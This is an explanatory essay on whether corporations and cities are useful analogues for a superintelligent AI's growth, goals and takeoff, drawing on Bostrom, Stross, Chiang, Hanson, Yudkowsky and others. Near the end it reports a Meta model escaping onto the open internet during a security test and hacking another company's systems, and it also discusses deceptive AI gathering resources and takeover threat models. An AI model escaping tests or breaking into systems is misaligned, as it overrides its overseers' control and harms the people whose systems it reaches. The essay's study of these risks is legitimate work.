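# Are corporations and other firms useful analogues for a superintelligent AI system's growth and goal-directedness?

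## What is being compared and why

A firm is an organisation that produces and sells things under common direction. Many firms do work that none of their members could do alone, and people on several sides of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) cite this as evidence about machines that might one day outthink everyone.

Boeing's 777 airliner shows that a firm can complete a project that no one person fully understands. Glende (1997), chief engineer for the aircraft's systems, looked back on the project in *The Boeing 777*. Between 1990 and the first delivery in May 1995, Boeing had to keep 4,500 engineers, 6,500 manufacturing employees and 200 suppliers informed of one another's work. At the peak of the design effort it ran 238 teams, each responsible for the parts, plans and tools of one area of the aircraft. Glende wrote that products had become so complex and jobs so specialised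 that there was "no single person understanding all aspects of the development task".

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans across almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has had one to study, but firms have left long records of how they grew, what they aimed at and how governments tried to restrain them. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says organisations are worth examining because they are past cases in which people built, and tried to control, something that regularly outperformed individuals. It lists several ways a group can outperform one person. For example, ten accountants can prepare more tax returns than one, specialists can pool skills that no one person has time to learn, and members can catch one another's mistakes.

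Small experiments support some of this. In a 1932 study that AI Impacts describes, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than people working alone. On problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions a group rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In a 1952 study using a game of twenty questions, groups also did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Because these groups had only two or four people, the results are weak evidence about a firm of thousands.

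### The terms of the debate

A corporation is a firm that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts and outlive everyone who founded it. Writers on AI often say "corporation" when their argument would apply to any large firm.

An entity is goal-directed if treating it as pursuing some outcome is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. For example, if a supplier fails, Boeing might find another and shift its schedule to protect the delivery date. An observer could predict both moves by assuming that Boeing wants to deliver aircraft at a profit. A firm can meet this definition without feeling or wanting anything in the way a person does.

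Coherence is how closely an entity's behaviour fits one stable, consistent set of goals. A firm can be goal-directed without being very coherent. Glende complained that on large aircraft projects, rivalries and misunderstandings between departments "take priority over what is best for the product". Each department may be pursuing sensible goals while undermining the work of others.

A misaligned entity pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it affects. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, calls AI systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. Those groups can disagree, so it matters whose goals the entity conflicts with. For example, a tobacco company may serve its shareholders well while harming its customers.

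In recursive self-improvement, a system's gains in ability make it better at gaining further ability. Ordinary improvement lacks this feedback. Boeing designed the 777 with new methods, including a digital model that let engineers check that parts fitted before anyone made them. Glende reported 60% to 90% fewer design changes and fitting problems than on the earlier 767, and Boeing reused the methods on later aircraft. The improvement would count as recursive only if the better methods also made Boeing better at inventing methods.

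The usual candidate for such a loop in AI is AI research itself. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems speeding up research, which yields faster or more capable systems that speed up research again. The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and mathematically the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S shape long before that date. They add that nobody knows where friction would set in for automated AI research.

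Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People describe it as fast or slow, and as happening within one project or across many.

### Where firms fall among the forms of superintelligence

Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who at first did not count firms as superintelligences. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He granted that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but excluded them because they are not intellects and in many fields do much worse than a single brain. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

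Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave groups a place in the scheme by separating three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

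Firms come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk. They do well when a task breaks into many human-sized pieces that people can work on at once, such as the parts of a smartphone. But the encyclopaedia entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that such a system's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Present-day firms do not meet this condition because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence would have to outstrip.

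Corporations resemble a superintelligent AI least in speed. Adding staff speeds up parallel work, which people can divide and do at the same time, but it helps little with serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before. AISafety.info points out that no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute. *Superintelligence 5* makes a related point with the example of a shoplifter in a Target store. An employee can react at once, but only at the speed of one person. The company's contribution, such as the procedures and the incentive to step in, took months or years to work out beforehand.

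On quality, AISafety.info suggests in a thought experiment that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Many readers will find this plausible, but it is untested, and a firm could hire someone of Einstein's ability if it found one.

A digital system could in principle improve in all these ways at once. *Superintelligence 5* lists components about ten million times faster than neurons, memories that can be shared, and software that its owners can duplicate at will. A firm such as Boeing cannot copy its best engineer. The guide also reports Bostrom's view that each form could eventually produce the others. A slow collective might, for instance, build a fast machine, which makes it harder to say what organisations can and cannot do.

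### Organisations as a yardstick

Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all of them. They ran into a complication with this definition, because human groups keep getting better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and handing it the task.

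The DeepMind researchers' superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish about ten times faster or better. They compare the size of such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the experts put in at least 200,000 person-years of work, which the machine has to surpass within a year. If all of Boeing's 4,500 engineers had worked on the 777 for the full five years, they would have put in 22,500 person-years, about a ninth of that minimum.

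The group in this definition is also ideal. Genewein and colleagues mean the best that people drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether the answer comes from one individual or a team of the optimal size. Real firms lose effort in coordinating people as they grow, through communication, missing context and conflicting incentives. Glende described engineers on earlier projects throwing results "over the fence" to the next department. A machine could therefore outperform every existing firm and still not meet the DeepMind standard.

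Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies because they were less versatile than a person. By 2026, the well-run organisation had become the standard a superintelligence had to surpass. Some descriptions of superintelligence even resemble an organisation. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents (models that take actions over many steps to complete a task) as one possible route to superintelligence.

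### What people conclude from the likeness

Those who accept that corporations resemble superintelligent agents go on to draw very different conclusions.

Some hold that corporations are the real danger. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, judged the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots to be very small and thought that people were overlooking the artificial agents already among them. In his view, corporations participate in society as intelligent beings with interests of their own, and the pressing task is to define their rights and responsibilities. Corporations may well deserve more scrutiny, but that does not show that the risk from AI is small. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, makes this objection and calls the argument "derailing" unless someone has first argued separately that superintelligence is harmless or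 improbable.

Others find the likeness reassuring. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay in the online magazine Edge, describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. If humanity has lived with such entities and on the whole gained from them, it may do the same with intelligent machines. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treats an organisation and its computers as a single entity with intelligence, preferences and considerable power to satisfy them. If such entities have been improving themselves all along, a self-improving machine looks less like a break with the past.

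A third group draws lessons about control from corporations. Kolt, a legal scholar, observes that the law has for centuries had to deal with harm from corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities, and calls its record "mixed". One lesson is that legal recognition of corporations created powerful entities able to shape the law to their own ends, and AI agents with broad legal rights might do the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about using the corporate form for AI. It proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", so that the legal system can monitor the resources they acquire. Courts could then confiscate the assets of a misaligned A-corp or dissolve it. The paper concedes that an A-corp might help a deceptive AI gather resources sooner, but argues that without one the same AI would gather them by less visible means.

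### What makes an analogy good

People who argue by analogy start from known similarities between two things and infer that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows with an example. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of equal length do too.

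The usefulness of the comparison depends on whether the shared features produce the predicted result. The philosopher Mary Hesse required the known similarities to be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature being predicted in the new one. This is a little too strict, since it would rule out Benjamin Franklin's guess that lightning, like laboratory electricity, would be attracted to metal points, which he based only on a long list of shared properties. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection of some kind in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new one.

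Applying this test to the reassuring argument requires knowing why corporations have not been catastrophic. Arbital's answer is that they consist of people, most of whom would refuse to take part in a catastrophe, and that they live among rivals and governments at least as strong as they are. If those are the causes, other similarities between firms and AI systems do not strengthen the argument, however many there are. The prediction carries over only to an AI system under comparable restraints.

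The dispute is mainly about self-improvement, speed of growth and coherence of goals, and firms may resemble an AI system in only some of these respects. Firms may improve themselves slowly because they cannot redesign their employees' brains, a limit that might not apply to a program able to rewrite its own code. They may grow slowly because hiring and training take time, a delay that an AI system could avoid by copying software. But if they grow slowly because factories and power stations take time to build, copying software would not remove the delay. If firms are incoherent because their members want different things, whether an AI system would be similarly incoherent depends largely on whether its parts would also have different goals.

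## The view that corporations are already a slow kind of artificial intelligence

People have compared organisations to thinking machines since at least the early years of computing. In *The First Machine Intelligences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis credits the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". Wiener thought that when an organisation uses people as cogs, it hardly matters that the cogs are alive.

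The best-known versions of this view come from two science fiction writers, who published them within weeks of each other. In *Dude, you broke the future* (2018), the text of a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in December 2017, Charles Stross describes "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" and dates their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, a British law let anyone register a company for a fee; founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross wanted to use the history of companies to predict how intelligent software would behave. Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, wanted to explain why technology executives were so afraid of superintelligence.

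### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the fact that people make corporations, largely out of rules. Stross read his audience a definition by the eighteenth-century legal writer Stewart Kyd, who called a corporation a collection of individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and a legal capacity to act in several respects as an individual. He then asked whether this sounded like software.

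In *Emergences*, a talk to a group of scientists, Hillis (2019) adds that company rules have become harder to break. Employees could once quietly ignore a policy they found senseless or unkind. Now the policy is often built into the company's computers, so employees cannot solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Hillis therefore describes corporations as hybrids of people and technology that are becoming more like machines.

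A corporation also survives changes of staff. Stross compares employees to cells in a body, which can be replaced by other cells or sometimes by a prosthesis. He says even chief executives are dispensable if they damage the company. But he also says the typical life span of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. A company can leave the index by shrinking or merging without ceasing to exist, but many corporations still do not last long.

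The third step is that a corporation pursues a simple measure, revenue. Stross borrows the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips if it could. Companies state different goals, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, but according to Stross they all have the goal of generating revenue, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. A company usually earns money by doing what it says it does, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that the money comes in anyway.

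An older forum post, *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), offers a reason to think that the goal belongs to the company and not just to its staff. Suppose an employee, Joe, wants more money for himself. If Joe controlled Apple, Apple would give him its money. Instead, Apple tries to make money for Apple, so it seems to have a goal that resembles Joe's but has a different beneficiary. One commenter replied that "make money for Apple" just means "make money for Apple's shareholders", who are also people. Another view in the thread was that high executive pay shows some companies do end up serving employees like Joe.

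Stross says that real corporations have "multiple agendas": the stated business, profit, expansion into new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge. A paperclip maximiser is frightening because making paperclips is its only goal, so this is an important concession. How far profit outweighs a company's other aims is an empirical question.

Lastly, pursuing the measure sometimes harms people. Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could be brilliant yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that "we are already surrounded by machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", namely corporations. The people who run them are capable of insight, but in his view capitalism does not reward them for using it and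 teaches them to let the market decide what is good.

### Cars and cigarettes

Stross's main example is the car industry. Mass motoring needs petrol stations, pipelines and roads, and it benefits from laws that favour drivers over pedestrians, buses and trams. Stross says car companies therefore pay lobbyists, and pay bribes when they can get away with it. He gives the World Health Organization's figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year, and regards these deaths as side effects of the drive to sell new cars.

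The history of car safety equipment supports the claim that sales and welfare can diverge. Brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the early 1970s. Stross credits government regulation for the improvement. If he is right, manufacturers would have kept selling less safe cars for longer without it.

The example is weaker evidence that a corporation is an agent with a goal of its own. Stross concedes that the car industry by itself is not a pure paperclip maximiser. He has to add the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers, which have no common management. He also mentions Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines in the 1960s while making a fortune from shares in motorway builders. If Marples acted corruptly, as Stross implies,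 his own greed is enough to explain it. And people buy cars because they are useful, so only some of the deaths can count as the result of companies pursuing revenue against the public's wishes.

Cigarettes are a clearer example because they harm customers who use them as intended, and because the companies left records. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an opinion article, notes that tobacco industry documents exposed efforts to weaken public health measures against smoking. It compares this to the oil business, where researchers found that a major producer's public statements contradicted its own internal climate projections. Chiang's account would lead one to expect this gap between what people inside a company know and what the company tells the public.

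But tobacco executives and shareholders made money from cigarettes, so their self-interest could explain what the companies did. Arbital agrees that tobacco companies have at times acted "psychopathically", but argues that a corporation seldom pursues an interest of its own against the non-financial interests of all its executives, directors, employees and shareholders. Showing that a company has a will of its own would require such a case.

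### Whether corporations are intelligent

The argument so far combines two claims, that corporations are intelligent and that they are misaligned. Chiang and some others add a third, that corporations matter more than future AI. The third could be false even if the first two are true.

Those who favour the comparison disagree about intelligence. Hillis thinks that organisations perceive, decide and act, and that people who talk about what China wants are not speaking in metaphors. He admits that an organisation's goals are complex and often contradict each other, but calls them "true goals in the sense that they direct action".

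In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl went further and said, "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures." He considers a system intelligent if it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. His example is *kaizen*, a Japanese method of factory management that gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so they could improve their own part of it. Weyl does not regard such systems as misaligned. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people.

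In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to states, but argues that the state "is no smarter than the rest of us." He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man that people built to protect themselves. Hobbes did not credit this artificial man with superior intelligence, and thought that groups were often stupider than their members. Runciman says the state has "superagency", meaning that it can raise armies and taxes on a scale that no individual can.

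Runciman also argues that modern states and corporations, unlike the Roman Empire, resemble machines because people can copy them. A similar blueprint has made Denmark and South Korea rich, though they have little else in common. He calls the changes that followed the spread of these organisations, including a doubling of life expectancy, "the First Singularity". In futurist writing, "the Singularity" is the moment when advancing machines transform human life.

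The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi agree that the Singularity has already happened, but deny that it produced any new minds. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, which they regard as the models' much older cousins. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, used in an internet joke to depict chatbots.) In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) explains that markets, bureaucracies and language models all condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. For example, a car maker doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, because the price of a battery summarises the information it needs. But Farrell writes that "none are actually intelligent, or capable of making choices on their own behalf".

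Such a system can do harm without having goals. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with bad, using just enough good grain to reach a more profitable grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The crude grades and the people who exploited them can explain the farmers' losses without an artificial mind.

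The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, builds on their work and keeps the phrase "slow-AIs". His examples include the American use of body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War, so a state can evidently fix on a harmful measure without any profit motive. A commenter on *The UFAI among us*, apparently the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was once amused that people call corporations superintelligences but not governments and religions, which they are less keen to criticise. That complaint does not apply to Runciman, Weyl, Hillis or DeLong.

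### Whether corporations are misaligned

Corporations can have bad effects without being intelligent, so they could be misaligned even if Farrell and Shalizi are right. Hillis gives a general reason to expect misalignment, based on Ashby's law of requisite variety from the study of control systems. As he states it, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A large company has far more possible states than any one person, so no founder, shareholder or chief executive can fully control it. One of his examples is Facebook, where the business model caused conspiracy groups to flourish although nobody at the company had decided that they should.

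The law rules out complete control, but people often need much less. A driver can steer a car without knowing what every part of the engine is doing, and a regulator can require seat belts without understanding a car company's accounts.

When Hillis presented his argument, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people had on average become healthier and better able to achieve their own goals since industrialisation, when these superhuman agents appeared. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to be misaligned with those of individuals. Hillis answered that it depends on the balance of power, and that technology had recently done more for large corporations than for the individuals trying to influence them. The two positions are compatible, because Gopnik's evidence concerns the average effect of the past two centuries, during which much besides the corporation changed,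 while Hillis was worried about how the balance of power was changing.

The Edge essay on machine overlords calls corporations sociopaths, but argues that they do a lot of good because they have to compete for customers by offering products and services, and because they mostly obey the law. It predicts that the first superintelligent machines will be expensive to run, so they too would have to earn money by being useful. It describes a superintelligence in the hands of a government as a much greater danger, because governments make their own laws and compete by means that include war. The essay's optimism depends on the machines continuing to need paying customers, and it says they will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while".

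### Whether they matter more than future AI

Chiang wrote that he was far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent AI. He suggested that fear of AI was a projection, and that people in Silicon Valley imagined a machine that would stop at nothing because that was how they did business. Some writers still make this argument. *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, an August 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, calls the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up".

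The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepted much of the comparison, writing that corporations and superintelligences are both non-human optimisers and that both could know what people value without caring about it. The people at Facebook, for instance, know that offline friendships are worth having, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to using the likeness as evidence that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

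Alexander also disputed the story about projection. He pointed out that the worry about AI came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that others such as the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology executives did. Even if the worry had started in Silicon Valley, the motives of the people who held it would not show whether it was correct.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. They were partly right, but Chiang also made a claim about AI when he wrote that the doomsayers' fears, though probably sincere, need not reflect a real threat. His own example counts against that claim. If companies full of thoughtful people can act without insight, then great ability does not guarantee insight, and a very capable machine might lack it too.

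Yudkowsky's charge of "derailing" in the Arbital article does not entirely fit Stross and Chiang, who gave some reasons to think superintelligence improbable. Stross saw little evidence in 2017 that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, and he thought belief in the Singularity looked like a religion. Chiang observed that robots were far from being able to walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs. He later wrote an article against the idea that computers will make themselves ever smarter, concluding that the more one examines its assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes" (quoted in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

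Recent events have made it much harder to dismiss AI as too remote to worry about. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The following week, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The August article in Common Dreams, though scornful of the companies, describes how a Meta model got onto the open internet during a security test and hacked into another company's systems. Two other developers had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks.

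Hillis draws a more practical conclusion, which does not depend on AI being harmless. He says people should work out how to build laws like those proposed for hypothetical robots into corporations instead, which "ought to be an easier job". The record so far is discouraging. Stross notes that the European Union's rules on website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, and that Uber had been operating for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. He expected regulation to work even worse against true AIs, because they would develop too fast for the law to keep up.

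## The view that firms and cities show improvement to be gradual

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI system could improve itself quickly enough to far surpass everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for such a burst of improvement). Hanson used firms, and later cities, as evidence of how an AI might grow, whereas Stross and Chiang would use corporations as evidence of how one might behave. Hanson concluded that no small project was likely to outpace the rest of the world.

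### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson's opening post, "Fund UberTool?", starts from the fact that people use tools to make better tools. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a loop, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and each tool strongly aids the next, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually end soon. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

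He then asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading UberTool Corp's business plan. The company has found a promising loop and wants to spend millions pushing its tools through it. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. It will enter other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. A prize that large might justify investing even if the chance of success were tiny, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. A few days later he asked why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe that a small team of AI minds could do the same thing.

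Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains or industry. He thought farming, which Hanson had also listed, was too low a standard. If a project looked like a much larger innovation than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect than farming did. Both therefore thought an ordinary toolmaker would fail, but they disagreed about whether AI is an ordinary tool.

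### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson used the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, as a historical test. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought the conditions were close to ideal because Engelbart had understood the possibilities long before most people, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for many years.

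Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. According to Hanson, its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software demonstrated. Most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

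Engelbart's project is an imperfect test of the UberTool plan. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, and he showed his inventions to others instead of hoarding them. His team also ran out of money, so it is unclear what it would have done with more.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had followed the UberTool plan, but gave another reason in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone runs the compiler on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but the faster version is no better at finding further improvements, so the gain happens only once. In the same way, a word processor saves a writer from retyping a page but does not supply better ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing work spent dealing with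 the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

A small group also gets most of its progress from outside. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but other companies made the chips and generated the electricity. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

Yudkowsky used the multiplication factor *k*, from nuclear physics, to distinguish a loop that fades from one that explodes. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, after 10,000 rounds the reaction has shrunk to about 0.25% of its original size. If *k* is 1.0006, it has grown about 400 times. He thought the *k* of Engelbart's loop was well below one. For illustration, he supposed a 50% boost that led to another 10% and then another 1%. The total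 gain would be about 67%, which is useful but not enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could have a much higher *k* because it could work on the thinking itself, whereas Engelbart could not redesign his engineers' brains. For example, an AI that designed a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories could install it in itself, and the improved AI could then start on the next design problem.

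Hanson was not persuaded that this made AI a special case. In comments on Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic*, another post in the debate, he wrote that many important innovations let people change things they could not change before, which helps everything else grow. He asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive. He also doubted that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10% more productive, even at creating better computer tools.

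Nobody measured *k* for Engelbart's team, so the team's failure fits both explanations. But if Hanson is right, an AI that can rewrite itself will still have to wait for thousands of small insights from people and other machines, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation implies that it may be able to produce those insights itself.

### A theory of cities

Hanson returned to the subject in *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York, equal in area to a square 52 miles on a side, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006, not counting buildings. He thought people paid so much mainly because of how the city is organised. They want to be near the other people they expect to find there, and they expect both sides to gain. Anyone who could create the same expectation about another patch of land that size could sell it for trillions.

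These prices are a poor measure of organisation, since New York can hardly have become five times better organised in four years. But for his argument, Hanson needs to assume only that a well-organised city is worth a great deal.

He then told a story that parodied fears of AI. Some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a city around the latest technology. Each improvement attracts more people, which raises the gain from the next improvement. The geniuses spend their trillions on better theories and designs, and finally on a war machine that enslaves everyone else.

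Nobody worries about this, and Hanson thought they were right not to, because there is no such theory to discover in a flash of insight. New York took shape around old technology such as horses and typewriters, and no one deeply understands why it works so well. He thought cities work by "mostly getting lots of details right". New technology helps, but it arrives gradually, so no city is suddenly vastly better than the others. Hanson said the same of minds. Their parts depend on one another much as citizens do, and nobody knows enough to redesign a mind completely.

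In what is evidently his reply below the post, he allows for "a few unusually lumpy innovations", meaning ones that bring a large gain all at once, but says that most have come from many small gains.

### Whether minds improve the way cities do

The argument depends on the premise that minds are like cities in what it takes to improve them. Hanson hardly defends this premise beyond saying that both have many interdependent parts. But cities also improve slowly for reasons unrelated to complexity. Builders have to move millions of tons of material, residents have to relocate, and it takes years to find out whether a plan has worked. Planners also cannot build many versions of a city and keep the best one.

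Software developers can do something close to that. They can change a program, test it, undo the change if it fails, and copy the successful version to other computers. Training a neural network goes further, because an automatic process adjusts a vast number of internal settings without anyone understanding each one. So even if Hanson is right that a good mind depends on countless details, he could be wrong about how long it takes to get them right.

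The history of planned cities somewhat supports his view. Developers have funded entirely new cities, such as Songdo in South Korea, but these are not far better than older ones. Cost is therefore not the only obstacle, and planners seem to lack the knowledge to design a dramatically better city.

The best evidence against gradual improvement in minds comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA and much of the same large-scale brain structure, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. If a fairly small change in design once made such a difference, another might too. But people also owe much of their ability to what earlier generations taught them, and a chimpanzee has nothing comparable to draw on.

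The AI researcher François Chollet relied on this point in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a broader system, so nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent by itself. His example was children who grow up in the wild, who he said never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the visual cortex also develops badly without light, but this does not mean that the outside world contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution did not select for brains that could develop without light or company, because children nearly always had both.

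Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) probability of being heads, which is one half before any flips and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. A person is more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails alternated. None of these predictors would work in a world without patterns, but the real world has patterns. The theorem therefore does not rule out a mind more general than a human one, though this reply doesn't establish how soon anyone could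 build it.

Go is a more direct test of Hanson's view, because human skill at it came from the slow accumulation he describes. Players learned from stronger players and from a huge record of past games. The program AlphaGo started from that record. Less than two years later, as Yudkowsky recounted, AlphaGo Zero started without it, used a simpler design, and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. A single project had therefore recreated and exceeded the skill that a large community had built up over generations.

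Go is an unusually favourable case, since the rules never change and the program finds out at the end of each game whether it has won. With a new way of running a company, it may take years to find out whether it works. Yudkowsky also noted that nothing in this episode resembled an AI redesigning itself. The episode shows that abilities can rise suddenly without recursive self-improvement, so an argument that self-improvement is usually slow would not have helped anyone predict it.

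### Organisations that already improve themselves

Sebastian Benthall argued in 2012 that if organisations count as superhuman intelligences, an intelligence explosion may already be under way. His forum post treats an organisation and its computers as a single entity. People who fear superintelligence expect it to improve its own intelligence because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Benthall observed that organisations already do this when they hire analysts, buy computers and fund AI research. The discussion below the post includes the example of an organisation improving its task-tracking software, which makes its later improvements easier.

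Benthall still thought these organisations were probably unfriendly, were already competing for computing power in a way that threatened humanity, and deserved more attention than future AI.

The AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser had told Benthall that organisations were too narrow to count, because a company that drills oil wells better than any person may be no good at composing music. He added that an organisation's brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that an organisation needs only the skills that serve its goals, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. His answer is fair for calculation but less convincing for judgement and invention, which in 2012 still depended almost entirely on human brains.

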